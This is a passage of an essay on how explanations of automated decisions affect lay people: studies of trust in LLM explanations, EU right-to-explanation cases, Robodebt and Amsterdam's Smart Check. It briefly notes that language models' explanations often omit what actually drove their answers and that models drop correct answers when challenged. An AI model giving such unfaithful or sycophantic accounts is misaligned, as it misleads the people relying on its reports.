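In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested several kinds of explanation on problems that people couldn't easily solve. They recruited 125 people with a high-school education and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek's R1 model, half of which were correct. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 saw something different alongside the answers.

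| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Said it helped them understand how the AI got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | Not asked |
| R1's full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

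The last column measures how well people felt they understood how R1 reached its answer, not how well they actually understood it. Ratings were highest for a one-sided argument in favor of the answer. A different model wrote that argument after R1 had answered, so there is little reason to think it faithfully describes R1's reasoning. Ratings were lowest for R1's own chain of thought, the only text in the table that R1 wrote while working on the problem.

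When readers said R1's chain of thought had helped them understand, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. In this experiment, a confusing chain of thought was a fairly good sign that the answer was wrong, and readers who felt they could follow it accepted the answer too readily.

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides really help. Their figures support this less strongly than they suggest. The full chain of thought helped people accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. Arguments on both sides lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about seven percentage points, but with only about 100 such judgements per group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

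The case against an answer can also lack substance. In the researchers' example, R1 had correctly solved a calculus problem, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes people could make in such a calculation, without showing that R1 had made any of them. A reader who doesn't know calculus can't tell whether these warnings apply. Still, the idea is easy to try, and it might remind people that the answer could be wrong.

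### Length, tone and missing steps

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the wording of an explanation affects trust. 301 people read answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions from three language models, all now old, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They tended to overestimate this chance when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

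People may be applying a rule that works fairly well with other people. A colleague who can give detailed reasons for an answer has usually thought about it, while someone who is guessing tends to run out of things to say. A language model can write a detailed paragraph for any answer, so detail is weak evidence that the answer is right. Developers also train models on people's ratings, and Kim and colleagues note that people tend to prefer longer responses.

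A model gives each possible answer a probability, and these probabilities often matched the model's real accuracy more closely than readers' estimates of it did. Steyvers and colleagues therefore had the models begin their explanations with words that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the words matched the model's probability, readers' estimates became more accurate and readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The words gave readers information that the usual explanations had left out, though they don't explain anything about the question itself.

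Tone can also make people read less critically. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one picture with a short scenario, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's written reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and put one kind of error into the rest. They asked readers whether they saw an error, agreed with the verdict, and would trust the system with similar judgements.

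When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69% of readers reported an error, and when it included an invented detail, 66% did. When an important step was missing, only 39% did, and readers' trust fell much less than for the other errors. About 16% reported an error in reasoning that had none. Phrases such as "without doubt" cut the odds that a reader would report an error by roughly two-fifths, but made no detectable difference to how much people said they trusted the system.

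Readers who agreed with the verdict reported fewer errors. Perhaps people don't look hard for mistakes in an argument whose conclusion they like, or perhaps finding a mistake makes them disagree. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities. It also can't show whether participants would have done better without seeing any reasoning, because all of them saw some.

The result for missing steps matters most for our loan applicant. A letter from the bank that mentions her income but leaves out her postcode contains no contradiction or invented fact. Park's readers could at least compare the reasoning with the picture and the scenario, but the applicant can't see what the bank's model used.

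### When a reader can check

Explanations also helped people in some of the same experiments. When Theta wrongly claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. That is roughly half, so readers could see from the explanation that the answer was wrong. Three of Theta's 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way, and people rejected those answers more often than wrong answers with consistent explanations or with none. The researchers hadn't planned these contradictions, so those three questions might have differed from the others in other ways too.

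This reader doesn't need to know anything about Brazil, and the check takes a few seconds. OpenAI had a similar advantage when it trained a model to write school arithmetic solutions that people could check. But someone who doesn't know calculus can read a page of it carefully and be no closer to finding the mistake. Fok and Weld, whom Palod and colleagues cite, found that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, and they link this to whether people can verify the answer.

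People also have to make the effort to use an explanation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the value of an explanation depended on how much effort this took. In others, designs that forced people to think for themselves reduced overreliance but took more effort. A bank could try this by having its staff write down their own view of an application before they see the model's assessment.

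Sources also let people check an answer. In Theta's case, they made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, although people clicked a link only about a quarter of the time. When an explanation came with the sources, people accepted wrong answers nearly as often as they did with no explanation or sources. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, which isn't always true of links from chatbots. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* also cites research in which citations raised trust in answers they only weakly supported.

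An older and smaller study of fact-checking, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023), fits this pattern. Its participants were overconfident in their wrong judgements.

### Asking a question back

A reader who doesn't understand an explanation, or suspects it is incomplete, could ask about it. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants could send as many follow-up messages as they wanted, whether to ask for sources, request a simpler explanation, or challenge an answer. They looked for sources to check details and trusted ChatGPT less when its statements conflicted.

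This test is useful and requires no expertise, but it isn't very reliable, because language models often change their answers when people challenge them or reword a question, and the first answer may have been right. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the conversations helped.

An explanation can also make people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was right, participants wanted to ask one 71% of the time if it gave only the answer, but only 28% if it added an explanation. When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation lowered the figure from 65% to 28%. Participants were equally satisfied with explanations of right and wrong answers, so they had little reason to ask questions that might have exposed a mistake.

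The bank's chatbot might help our applicant understand the letter. But if the chatbot has access only to the letter, it can't tell her anything about the decision that isn't already there.

### What the applicant could use

An explanation helps a lay person most when it contains a specific claim she can check against what she already knows. If a bank writes that it refused her a loan because she earns £13,000, and she earns £31,000, she can find the mistake without knowing anything about AI. She knows her own circumstances better than the bank does, an advantage that the participants in these experiments didn't have. If the bank writes instead that her "overall profile" fell short, she has nothing to check, and fluent paragraphs about responsible lending might only persuade her to give up.

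The letter should also say how certain the decision was and what counted in her favour, since giving only the reasons against her makes a doubtful decision look clear. She also has to be able to use the information, for example to correct her income details, apply again with a better chance, or ask for a person to review the decision. The jurors valued explanations for much the same reasons.

None of this would reveal that an otherwise accurate letter had left out her postcode. To find that out, she would still need someone to run the model again without the postcode.

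## The refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. European law gave her a right to an explanation, and she spent years in the courts trying to get one.

The courts call her CK. Most of what is publicly known about her case comes from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave on 27 February 2025.

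### An explanation that did not match the refusal

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) lets people subject to certain automated decisions demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her this information. The company went to court, arguing that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company.

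That decision was final, but Dun & Bradstreet told CK nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, and in January 2020 the city refused, saying the company had already met its obligation. She challenged the refusal. Two years later the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court, sent the CJEU a long list of questions about what the law required. The CJEU then paused her case for 14 months while it dealt with another case about credit scoring.

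Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score indicating very good credit standing. The Vienna court saw clear signs that this information was wrong, because the real assessment was that she couldn't be trusted with €10 a month.

The company's explanation was legible, and plausible enough to satisfy the city, but it doesn't seem to have been faithful. CK could tell something was wrong only because the score contradicted the refusal. If the company had sent her a bad score with the same sentence about equal weighting, she would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

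The Vienna court asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet should have to provide. The expert's list included the personal data used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it applied its stated rule consistently. If the company had used that rule only for CK, the other scores would not fit it.

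### What the Court required

The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, says this settled a long argument about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation.

The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because most people couldn't follow either. The company must give this explanation even if its system is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), how it used them.

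So the law requires an explanation to be both legible and faithful. The Court reasoned that the GDPR allows people to give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly if they don't know why the decision went against them.

The Court also dealt with the contradictory score. If Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a different profile from the one it gave the phone company, she has a right to see the one it gave the phone company, and Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it arrived at that profile.

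The CJEU was less helpful on how a person can check an explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether an explanation must contain enough information for the person to verify that it is true. The CJEU pointed to her separate right to check that her personal data are correct, but it didn't adopt the expert's list. A person who receives a clear explanation that sounds accurate may therefore still be unable to verify it.

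### One scoring rule, explained in three ways

Suppose a credit agency scores phone customers by this invented rule:

> score = 200 + 3 × age + 10 × years at current address + 0.05 × monthly income in euros + district points

A district gets 0, 30 or 60 points, depending on how many people there have missed payments. The phone company accepts anyone who scores at least 450.

The agency's records show a customer who is 30, has lived at her address for one year, earns €2,000 a month and lives in a district worth 0 points. Her score is 200 + 90 + 10 + 100 + 0 = 400, so the company refuses her.

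The agency could send her the formula. This formula is simple enough for some customers to use, though a real one may have hundreds of inputs. But from the formula alone, she can't see what the agency entered for her, so she can't find a mistake in her own record.

An explanation that would probably meet the Court's standard might read:

> We used your age (30), your time at your current address (1 year), your monthly income (€2,000) and your postcode. Everyone starts with 200 points. Your age added 90 points, your time at the address 10 and your income 100. Your postcode added none, because many people in your district have missed payments. In the best-rated districts it would have added 60. Your total was 400, and the phone company requires 450.

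Or the agency could send a counterfactual:

> With a monthly income of €3,000, your score would have passed.

This is true, because another €1,000 adds 50 points. But suppose the agency's record is out of date, and the customer has lived at her address for seven years. The full explanation shows her the mistake. Correcting it would add 60 points and take her to 460, enough for the contract. The counterfactual doesn't mention her address, so she might conclude that she earns too little.

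| What the agency sends | What it helps her contest |
|---|---|
| The formula | The choice of factors and their weights, if she can read it |
| The full explanation | The wrong address record, the use of her postcode, and any slip in the addition |
| The income counterfactual | The income figure, if she already earns €3,000 or more |

The postcode also matters legally, because German law forbids scores based only on address data and requires anyone who uses such data to notify the person beforehand. The CJEU (2023) quotes this law in its judgment on the credit agency SCHUFA. A German customer who received only the income counterfactual wouldn't know that the notification rule applied to her.

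The CJEU nevertheless held that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A Swiss legal commentary, CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, calls this a good method and cites Wachter and colleagues, who recommended it years earlier.

A single sentence about income probably wouldn't be enough, though, because the customer couldn't tell from it which data the agency used. A counterfactual for every fact would come much closer to being enough. She would have passed with an income of €3,000, with six years at her address, in one of the best-rated districts, or at the age of 47. A customer who had already lived at her address for seven years would see at once that the agency had the wrong figure.

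### Trade secrets

The imaginary agency disclosed its whole rule. Real agencies object that competitors could copy such information. Austrian law used to support them by generally denying people access to information about themselves if that access would compromise a company's trade secret.

The CJEU held that a country can't decide this in advance for every case. A company that claims secrecy can't refuse to tell the person anything. It must hand the information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list.

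This arrangement gives the information to someone who can compel the company to answer questions. A judge who had the other customers' scores could check whether the company had applied its stated rule to them, which CK could not do. But the Court asked judges and authorities to weigh interests, and did not expressly tell them to test whether the explanation was true. They may also need expert help, as the Vienna court did. CMS notes that it is still unclear how much information a company must hand over and what safeguards will protect it, and suggests that this uncertainty might deter companies from pleading secrecy.

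### Which decisions the right covers

CK's right depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank could try to avoid the article by having an employee approve each result. A credit agency could argue that it only supplies a number and that its customers make the decisions.

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, made the second argument against a woman after a lender refused her a loan. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but wouldn't say which factors it used or how it weighted them. The CJEU held in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the agency would deny making a decision and the lender generally doesn't know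 how the agency calculates its scores.

Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, points out that the judgment doesn't settle when a score stops being decisive, or how anyone would prove it. Our loan applicant would face this problem if a loan officer had looked at her score along with her payslips. If the bank almost always refuses people with her score, the score probably counts as the decision. If the officer really weighs it against other evidence, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under this article. Only the bank has the figures that would show which is true.

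Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. A person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect her significantly, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, so this right could help the applicant whose loan officer made the final choice. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and it doesn't cover decisions made with a rule too simple to count as AI.

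Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that a package of amendments called the Omnibus has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. That is the safer date to plan for, because Article 86 depends on the Act's classification of high-risk systems, which is grouped with the postponed duties. A lawyer could still argue that Article 86 already applies, because it is in a different chapter from those duties.

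Article 86 also leaves unclear how much explanation it requires. An account of a system's "role" could be much vaguer than an account of the procedure it applied. CDBF thinks the judgment in CK's case could guide how Article 86 is interpreted, and CMS reported in March 2025 that a court had already referred questions about the article to the CJEU.

### If a language model made the decision

If the agency replaced its formula with a language model, the model might read the customer's file, refuse her and write that her income is too low. Neither of the CJEU's two judgments involved a language model. But the law requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied, and models often leave out things that changed their answers, so the model's sentence probably would not suffice on its own. If a judge asked how the agency knew that income was the reason, it could only point to the model's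 statement.

The agency could do better by rerunning the model with one fact changed at a time and telling the customer which changes reversed the refusal. The CJEU suggested providing this kind of information.

This test could still miss changes that matter only in combination. Under the invented rule, the customer wouldn't have qualified with either a district worth 30 points or two more years at her address, but both together would have brought her to exactly 450. A test that changed one fact at a time by those amounts would suggest that neither mattered.

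A language model would cause less trouble if it only wrote the letter and the formula still made the decision, because an employee could check the letter against the calculation. A model whose decisions the agency can't explain by any method is a harder case. Since the Court doesn't accept complexity as an excuse, the natural conclusion is that the agency shouldn't use that model for decisions of this kind.

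### What changed after the judgment

Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association. It warned that a general description of a scoring method would probably not be enough, and that an explanation must address the individual's own case. It also reminded the agencies that it could fine them.

Later that year it decided a case much like CK's. A man had applied for an energy contract through a broker. Within a minute he received one email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. The supplier, which handled up to 10,000 applications a month, had used a score from the credit agency KSV1870. When he asked for an explanation, the supplier referred him to the agency's information, and the agency told him its scores could support other companies' decisions.

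The supplier argued that the refusal hadn't significantly affected him because he got another contract. The authority found that the other contract was more expensive. It ordered both companies to explain the score within four weeks, in terms an average person could understand. They had to disclose which data went into the score, the mathematical principles behind it, how each piece of data influenced the result, and how the score could affect a contract (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The authority also banned KSV1870 from calculating scores about him for automated decisions unless he consented. The order imposed a real consequence and was far more specific than the one CK had won in 2019.

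Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the VwGH (2025), then heard a case in which a company had supplied a fuller explanation during the litigation and argued that this ended the dispute. The public body that had brought the appeal still thought the explanation was incomplete. The court held that it couldn't treat the matter as closed without first deciding how much explanation the law required.

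A March 2026 ruling by the same court was better for the industry. Extrajournal's *CRIF verteidigt seine Auskünfte vor dem VwGH mit Baker McKenzie* (2026) gives the account of the winning side, the credit agency CRIF. It says a company can keep partial scores and parts of its model secret if they would reveal protected methods, but only after someone has weighed the interests in the particular case. If the imaginary agency withheld its partial scores, the customer would still see that it had recorded one year at her address instead of seven, but she wouldn't know that correcting the error would get her the contract.

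People can also challenge a score without knowing how the agency calculated it, by objecting to where the data came from. In August 2026 Austria's Supreme Court ruled against the credit agency CRIF, which had used names, addresses and birth dates originally collected for marketing. Kosmo's *OGH-Urteil gegen CRIF* reports that this was unlawful even where the agency used the data only to identify the person it was scoring. In a separate action, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems accuses CRIF of collecting people's data unlawfully. Dax (2026), in *Kreditauskunftsfirma vor Gericht*, describes this action as part of the largest collective lawsuit so far.

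In Germany, SCHUFA changed its scoring as well as its explanations. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* reports that since 17 March 2026 SCHUFA's main score has used 12 criteria, down from about 250, and that consumers can add up the points themselves. A person can now check an explanation much more easily because she can compare her total with the one SCHUFA gives the bank. The comparison doesn't show whether the 12 criteria are fair, and a simpler score may predict less well.

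CK's case went back to the court in Vienna, because the CJEU interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. What she finally received doesn't appear to be public.

### Can an explanation shift the blame?

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, warn that explanations a system produces after its decision may weaken accountability. People may come to think that a system that gives reasons can itself deserve blame, and pay less attention to its designers. They may also blame the person affected by the decision, because the explanation makes her seem to have had some control over the result.

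The counterfactual "With a monthly income of €3,000, your score would have passed" can lead the customer to think that she failed by earning too little, although hardly anyone can raise their income by half to get a phone contract. She has even less control over her age. The counterfactual also holds the company's and the agency's choices fixed. She would have passed if the phone company had set its limit at 400, or if the agency had given every district 60 points, but a company is unlikely to tell her so.

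The best reply is the CJEU's reasoning that a customer can't contest a decision effectively without knowing the reasons for it. Withholding them would therefore protect the designers even more. An explanation also doesn't have to read like advice. The longer letter to the imaginary customer shows that the phone company set the limit and that the agency chose to count her district, so she knows whose choices to dispute.

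The energy customer's case complicates this reply a little, because he successfully contested his score before anyone properly explained it to him. He threatened to sue over any false data, and KSV1870 treated this as a request for a correction, rechecked the score by hand and improved it. But the new score came too late for the contract he had wanted, and he couldn't tell what had been wrong with the old one or whether the same thing might happen again.

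Lima and colleagues are right that an explanation alone won't make a company accountable, and they call for firm regulation so that designers can't escape responsibility. A right to contest also needs somebody willing to enforce it. CK had a final court decision in her favour, but the City of Vienna still refused to make the company do anything more.

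## Two welfare systems, Robodebt and Smart Check

CK couldn't find out how the credit agency had scored her. But in the Australian scheme known as Robodebt, the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients using a rule that anyone can check with a pocket calculator. The scheme still took more than four years to stop. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out suspect welfare applications, made it easy to inspect, and dropped it after a short trial. People could explain both systems, so neither government could blame what went wrong on technology nobody could understand.

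### A debt made by division

Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits. The tax office usually had only a yearly figure from each employer. Under Robodebt, Centrelink compared the two records and asked the recipient to explain any difference. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be years old, the system spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and used that average to work out what she should have received.

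Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 on benefits with no earnings. She reports all of this correctly. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also a simplified benefit of A$550 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Each fortnight | While working | While on benefits |
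|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$550 |
| Benefit the system thinks she was due | Not relevant | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

The system calculates that she owes 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, when she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which people who move on and off benefits often don't have.

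Officials had averaged incomes before Robodebt, but they had usually asked employers for the missing details first. Robodebt left recipients to get those details themselves. In *Beware of Government by AI*, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe this as reversing the burden of proof, because citizens have to prove their innocence.

### Who knew that it was unlawful

Government lawyers advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income didn't fit the law on benefits. The proposal that went to the cabinet left this advice out. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal. An appeal would have risked a ruling it had to follow in every case. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so Carney's rulings affected only the cases before him,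 and the department kept averaging everyone else's income. A Senate committee recommended that year that the government pause the scheme, but the government continued it. In 2018 an outside law firm sent the department a draft opinion that the method was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, and the department cancelled her debt, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato's case got further. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for her debt. Days earlier, it had announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone.

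Ramos and Stojmenova Duh put the total the government claimed at A$1.7 billion, from 433,000 people. It had collected about A$750 million of this. To settle a class action, in which one case covers everyone affected, the government agreed to repay the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay a further A$112 million. A judge approved the settlement in 2021.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to testify and hand over documents, then took evidence from ministers and officials. It also heard from mothers who said their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Its 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and set out the history of the legal warnings. Lawyers for the class action used the new evidence to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

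Taxpayers funded the compensation, and individual officials faced much lighter consequences. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. Only those still employed could be fined or demoted. The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the national anti-corruption body, which declined to investigate them. A watchdog found that the body's head, who knew one of the six, had not properly kept out of that decision. In February 2025 the body reversed the decision and opened an investigation.

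### What the simple rule contributed

By early 2017 journalists and volunteers could explain in a paragraph why the debts were wrong, so a lack of explanation wasn't why Robodebt continued for another two and a half years. The scheme stopped when a claimant brought a case that the department could no longer avoid, in a court whose ruling would have applied to everyone. The larger sum of compensation came after an inquiry forced officials to say what they had known.

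Because the rule was simple, a lawyer could show the mistake without an expert witness or access to the software. Every averaged debt relied on the same flawed step, so Amato's case undermined all of them, and hundreds of thousands of people could sue together. The rule's simplicity also makes it hard for officials to claim that nobody understood what the computer was doing, since their own lawyers had assessed the method before anyone switched it on.

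A court can also act against an opaque system. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe an algorithm in Arkansas that helped decide how much home care disabled people received. Nobody, including its creators, could fully explain it, and a federal court called it "wildly irrational". The lack of an explanation counted against the state. So a simple rule makes a wrong easier to prove, but a judge who is willing to hold opacity against the government can rule against it even when the system is too complex to explain.

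### How Smart Check scored an applicant

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019, when Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The national government, with the help of an algorithm, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the scandal brought down the cabinet in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with real errors.

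The city chose a model called an *explainable boosting machine*. In training, the program makes thousands of small corrections to its predictions, each based on a single characteristic of the applicant. The corrections for each characteristic add up to a curve. One curve might show how much each number of registered addresses raises or lowers the score. (Some versions add curves for pairs of characteristics.) To score an applicant, the program adds up one value from each curve and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Smart Check used 15 characteristics and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

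Suppose an applicant's values add up to 0.4, and 0.3 of that comes from her number of addresses. The conversion formula is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−total), so she scores 0.60 and Smart Check flags her. Without the 0.3, she would score 0.52 and Smart Check wouldn't flag her. If the city has one address too many on file, she can see from this explanation what to correct.

The explanation is also faithful, because the curves are the model itself, not an explanation added later. But they don't show why having several addresses should count against anyone. The program learned them from 3,400 past investigations, and caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate.

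According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system in its Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the decision, so a flag did not automatically lead to a refusal. But an investigator could demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, and the applicant's payments might be late in the meantime.

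### Four ways to count the wrongly flagged

The 15 characteristics included assets and previous benefits, but not sex, nationality, age or postcode, so someone who studied every curve would not have seen nationality in any of them. Yet when the city ran the first model on recent applications in 2022, non-Dutch applicants fared worse.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* measures the difference in four ways. "Wrongly flagged" means the model flagged an application but a human expert found nothing that warranted investigation.

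| Measure | Question | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of all applicants did the model flag? | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | What share of all applicants did it wrongly flag? | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Of those with nothing to investigate, what share did it flag? | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flagged, what share did it wrongly flag? | 33.33% | 39.60% |

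Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures. Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because flags against them were more often mistaken. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly.

Equalising the share of applicants wrongly flagged widens the gap in the false discovery rate. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model rightly flagged about 354 and wrongly flagged 177. Suppose the city cut the 177 to 137, to match the Dutch figure, and lost none of the correct flags. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would fall to 137 of 491 flags, or 28%, while the Dutch rate stayed at 40%. The gap would grow from 6 percentage points to 12. Lighthouse Reports found that this gap did grow substantially in practice. No calculation can settle which measure is fair, so somebody has to choose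 one and can then be required to defend the choice.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Where an investigation had been justified, cases involving people with a Western nationality counted for more and those involving people with a non-Western nationality counted for less. Where an investigation had not been justified, the city did the opposite. The new model therefore learned a weaker link between having a non-Western nationality and being worth investigating.

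| Group the model wrongly flagged more often | First model | After correction | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| By citizenship | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Neither | Dutch |
| By Western or non-Western nationality | Non-Western, almost twice as often | Almost no difference | Not given |
| By sex | Men, by 14% | Men, much as before | Women, by 22% |

In the pilot, which ran for a few months in 2023, the bias by citizenship and sex reversed. The model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city hadn't checked for bias.

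Nobody has a settled explanation for the reversal, and chance may account for some of it. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. If half came from each sex and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of the men, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction about one time in seven. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the city couldn't "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, which seems fair given such a small sample.

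Accounts also differ on how well Smart Check worked. The two journalistic accounts report that it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at picking the right ones. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes a final evaluation in which Smart Check appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false accusations. Either verdict is hard to confirm because, as Lighthouse Reports points out, the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications.

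### The people who objected and the man who stopped it

In late 2021 the city took its plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Before the city used the system on anyone, officials carefully explained the purpose of the model, the data and the tests for bias to these lay citizens and answered their questions.

In March 2022 they told the city to stop. They thought the early version was discriminatory because it treated age as a sign of fraud. They considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

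The city removed age and some other characteristics and carried on. So the explanation helped the council understand the model well enough to improve it, but gave the council no power to refuse it. De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree. That may be true, but two of the council's three objections would apply even to a perfectly accurate model, and a better explanation of the curves could not have answered them. The first test results, two months later, also showed that the council's fear of discrimination was reasonable.

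Elected councillors had even less say at first. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, learned of the project the month its pilot was due to start, after the city had worked on it for years.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, had recommended this earlier in the month. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The council agreed with his decision the following April. The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

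This is the kind of accountability Bovens describes, and it worked partly in advance, because Groot Wassink acted in the expectation of questions from people who could damage him politically. No Australian minister seems to have felt the same pressure between 2015 and 2019, though the fault in Robodebt was easier to explain.

Stopping Smart Check put caseworkers back in charge of the screening, although the city had tested them and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the choice "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by the time the reporters asked in 2025.

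### Explaining to the public instead of the person

The Participation Council's complaint about democratic control resembles an argument by the philosopher Seth Lazar. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he argues that governments and companies using algorithms to govern people owe an explanation mainly to the whole political community, and only partly to the individuals they make decisions about.

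Lazar starts from the idea that whether power over others is justified depends on how it is used and who granted it, as well as on its results. The powerful should follow public rules, treat like cases alike and be open to challenge when they go wrong, and in a democracy their authority has to come from the people they govern. But citizens can't authorise power they can't see, or withdraw their authorisation. Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables by a secret draw and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish, he can't show that he is a constable, and Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey. The town has failed to give him authority because nobody can check that he has it.

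Those who govern must be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether they had the right to make them and made them properly. Citizens need to know which rule the system applied, what evidence it used, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and who made the choices behind it. They don't need an account of every calculation. Lazar uses Robodebt as an example because an explanation of its decisions showed that it applied a rule it should not have applied.

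Some people whose income Robodebt averaged really had been overpaid. If the debt it calculated for such a person happened to be right, that person may have little to complain about. On Lazar's view, everyone else still has a complaint, because the government took the money in their name by a method it had no right to use.

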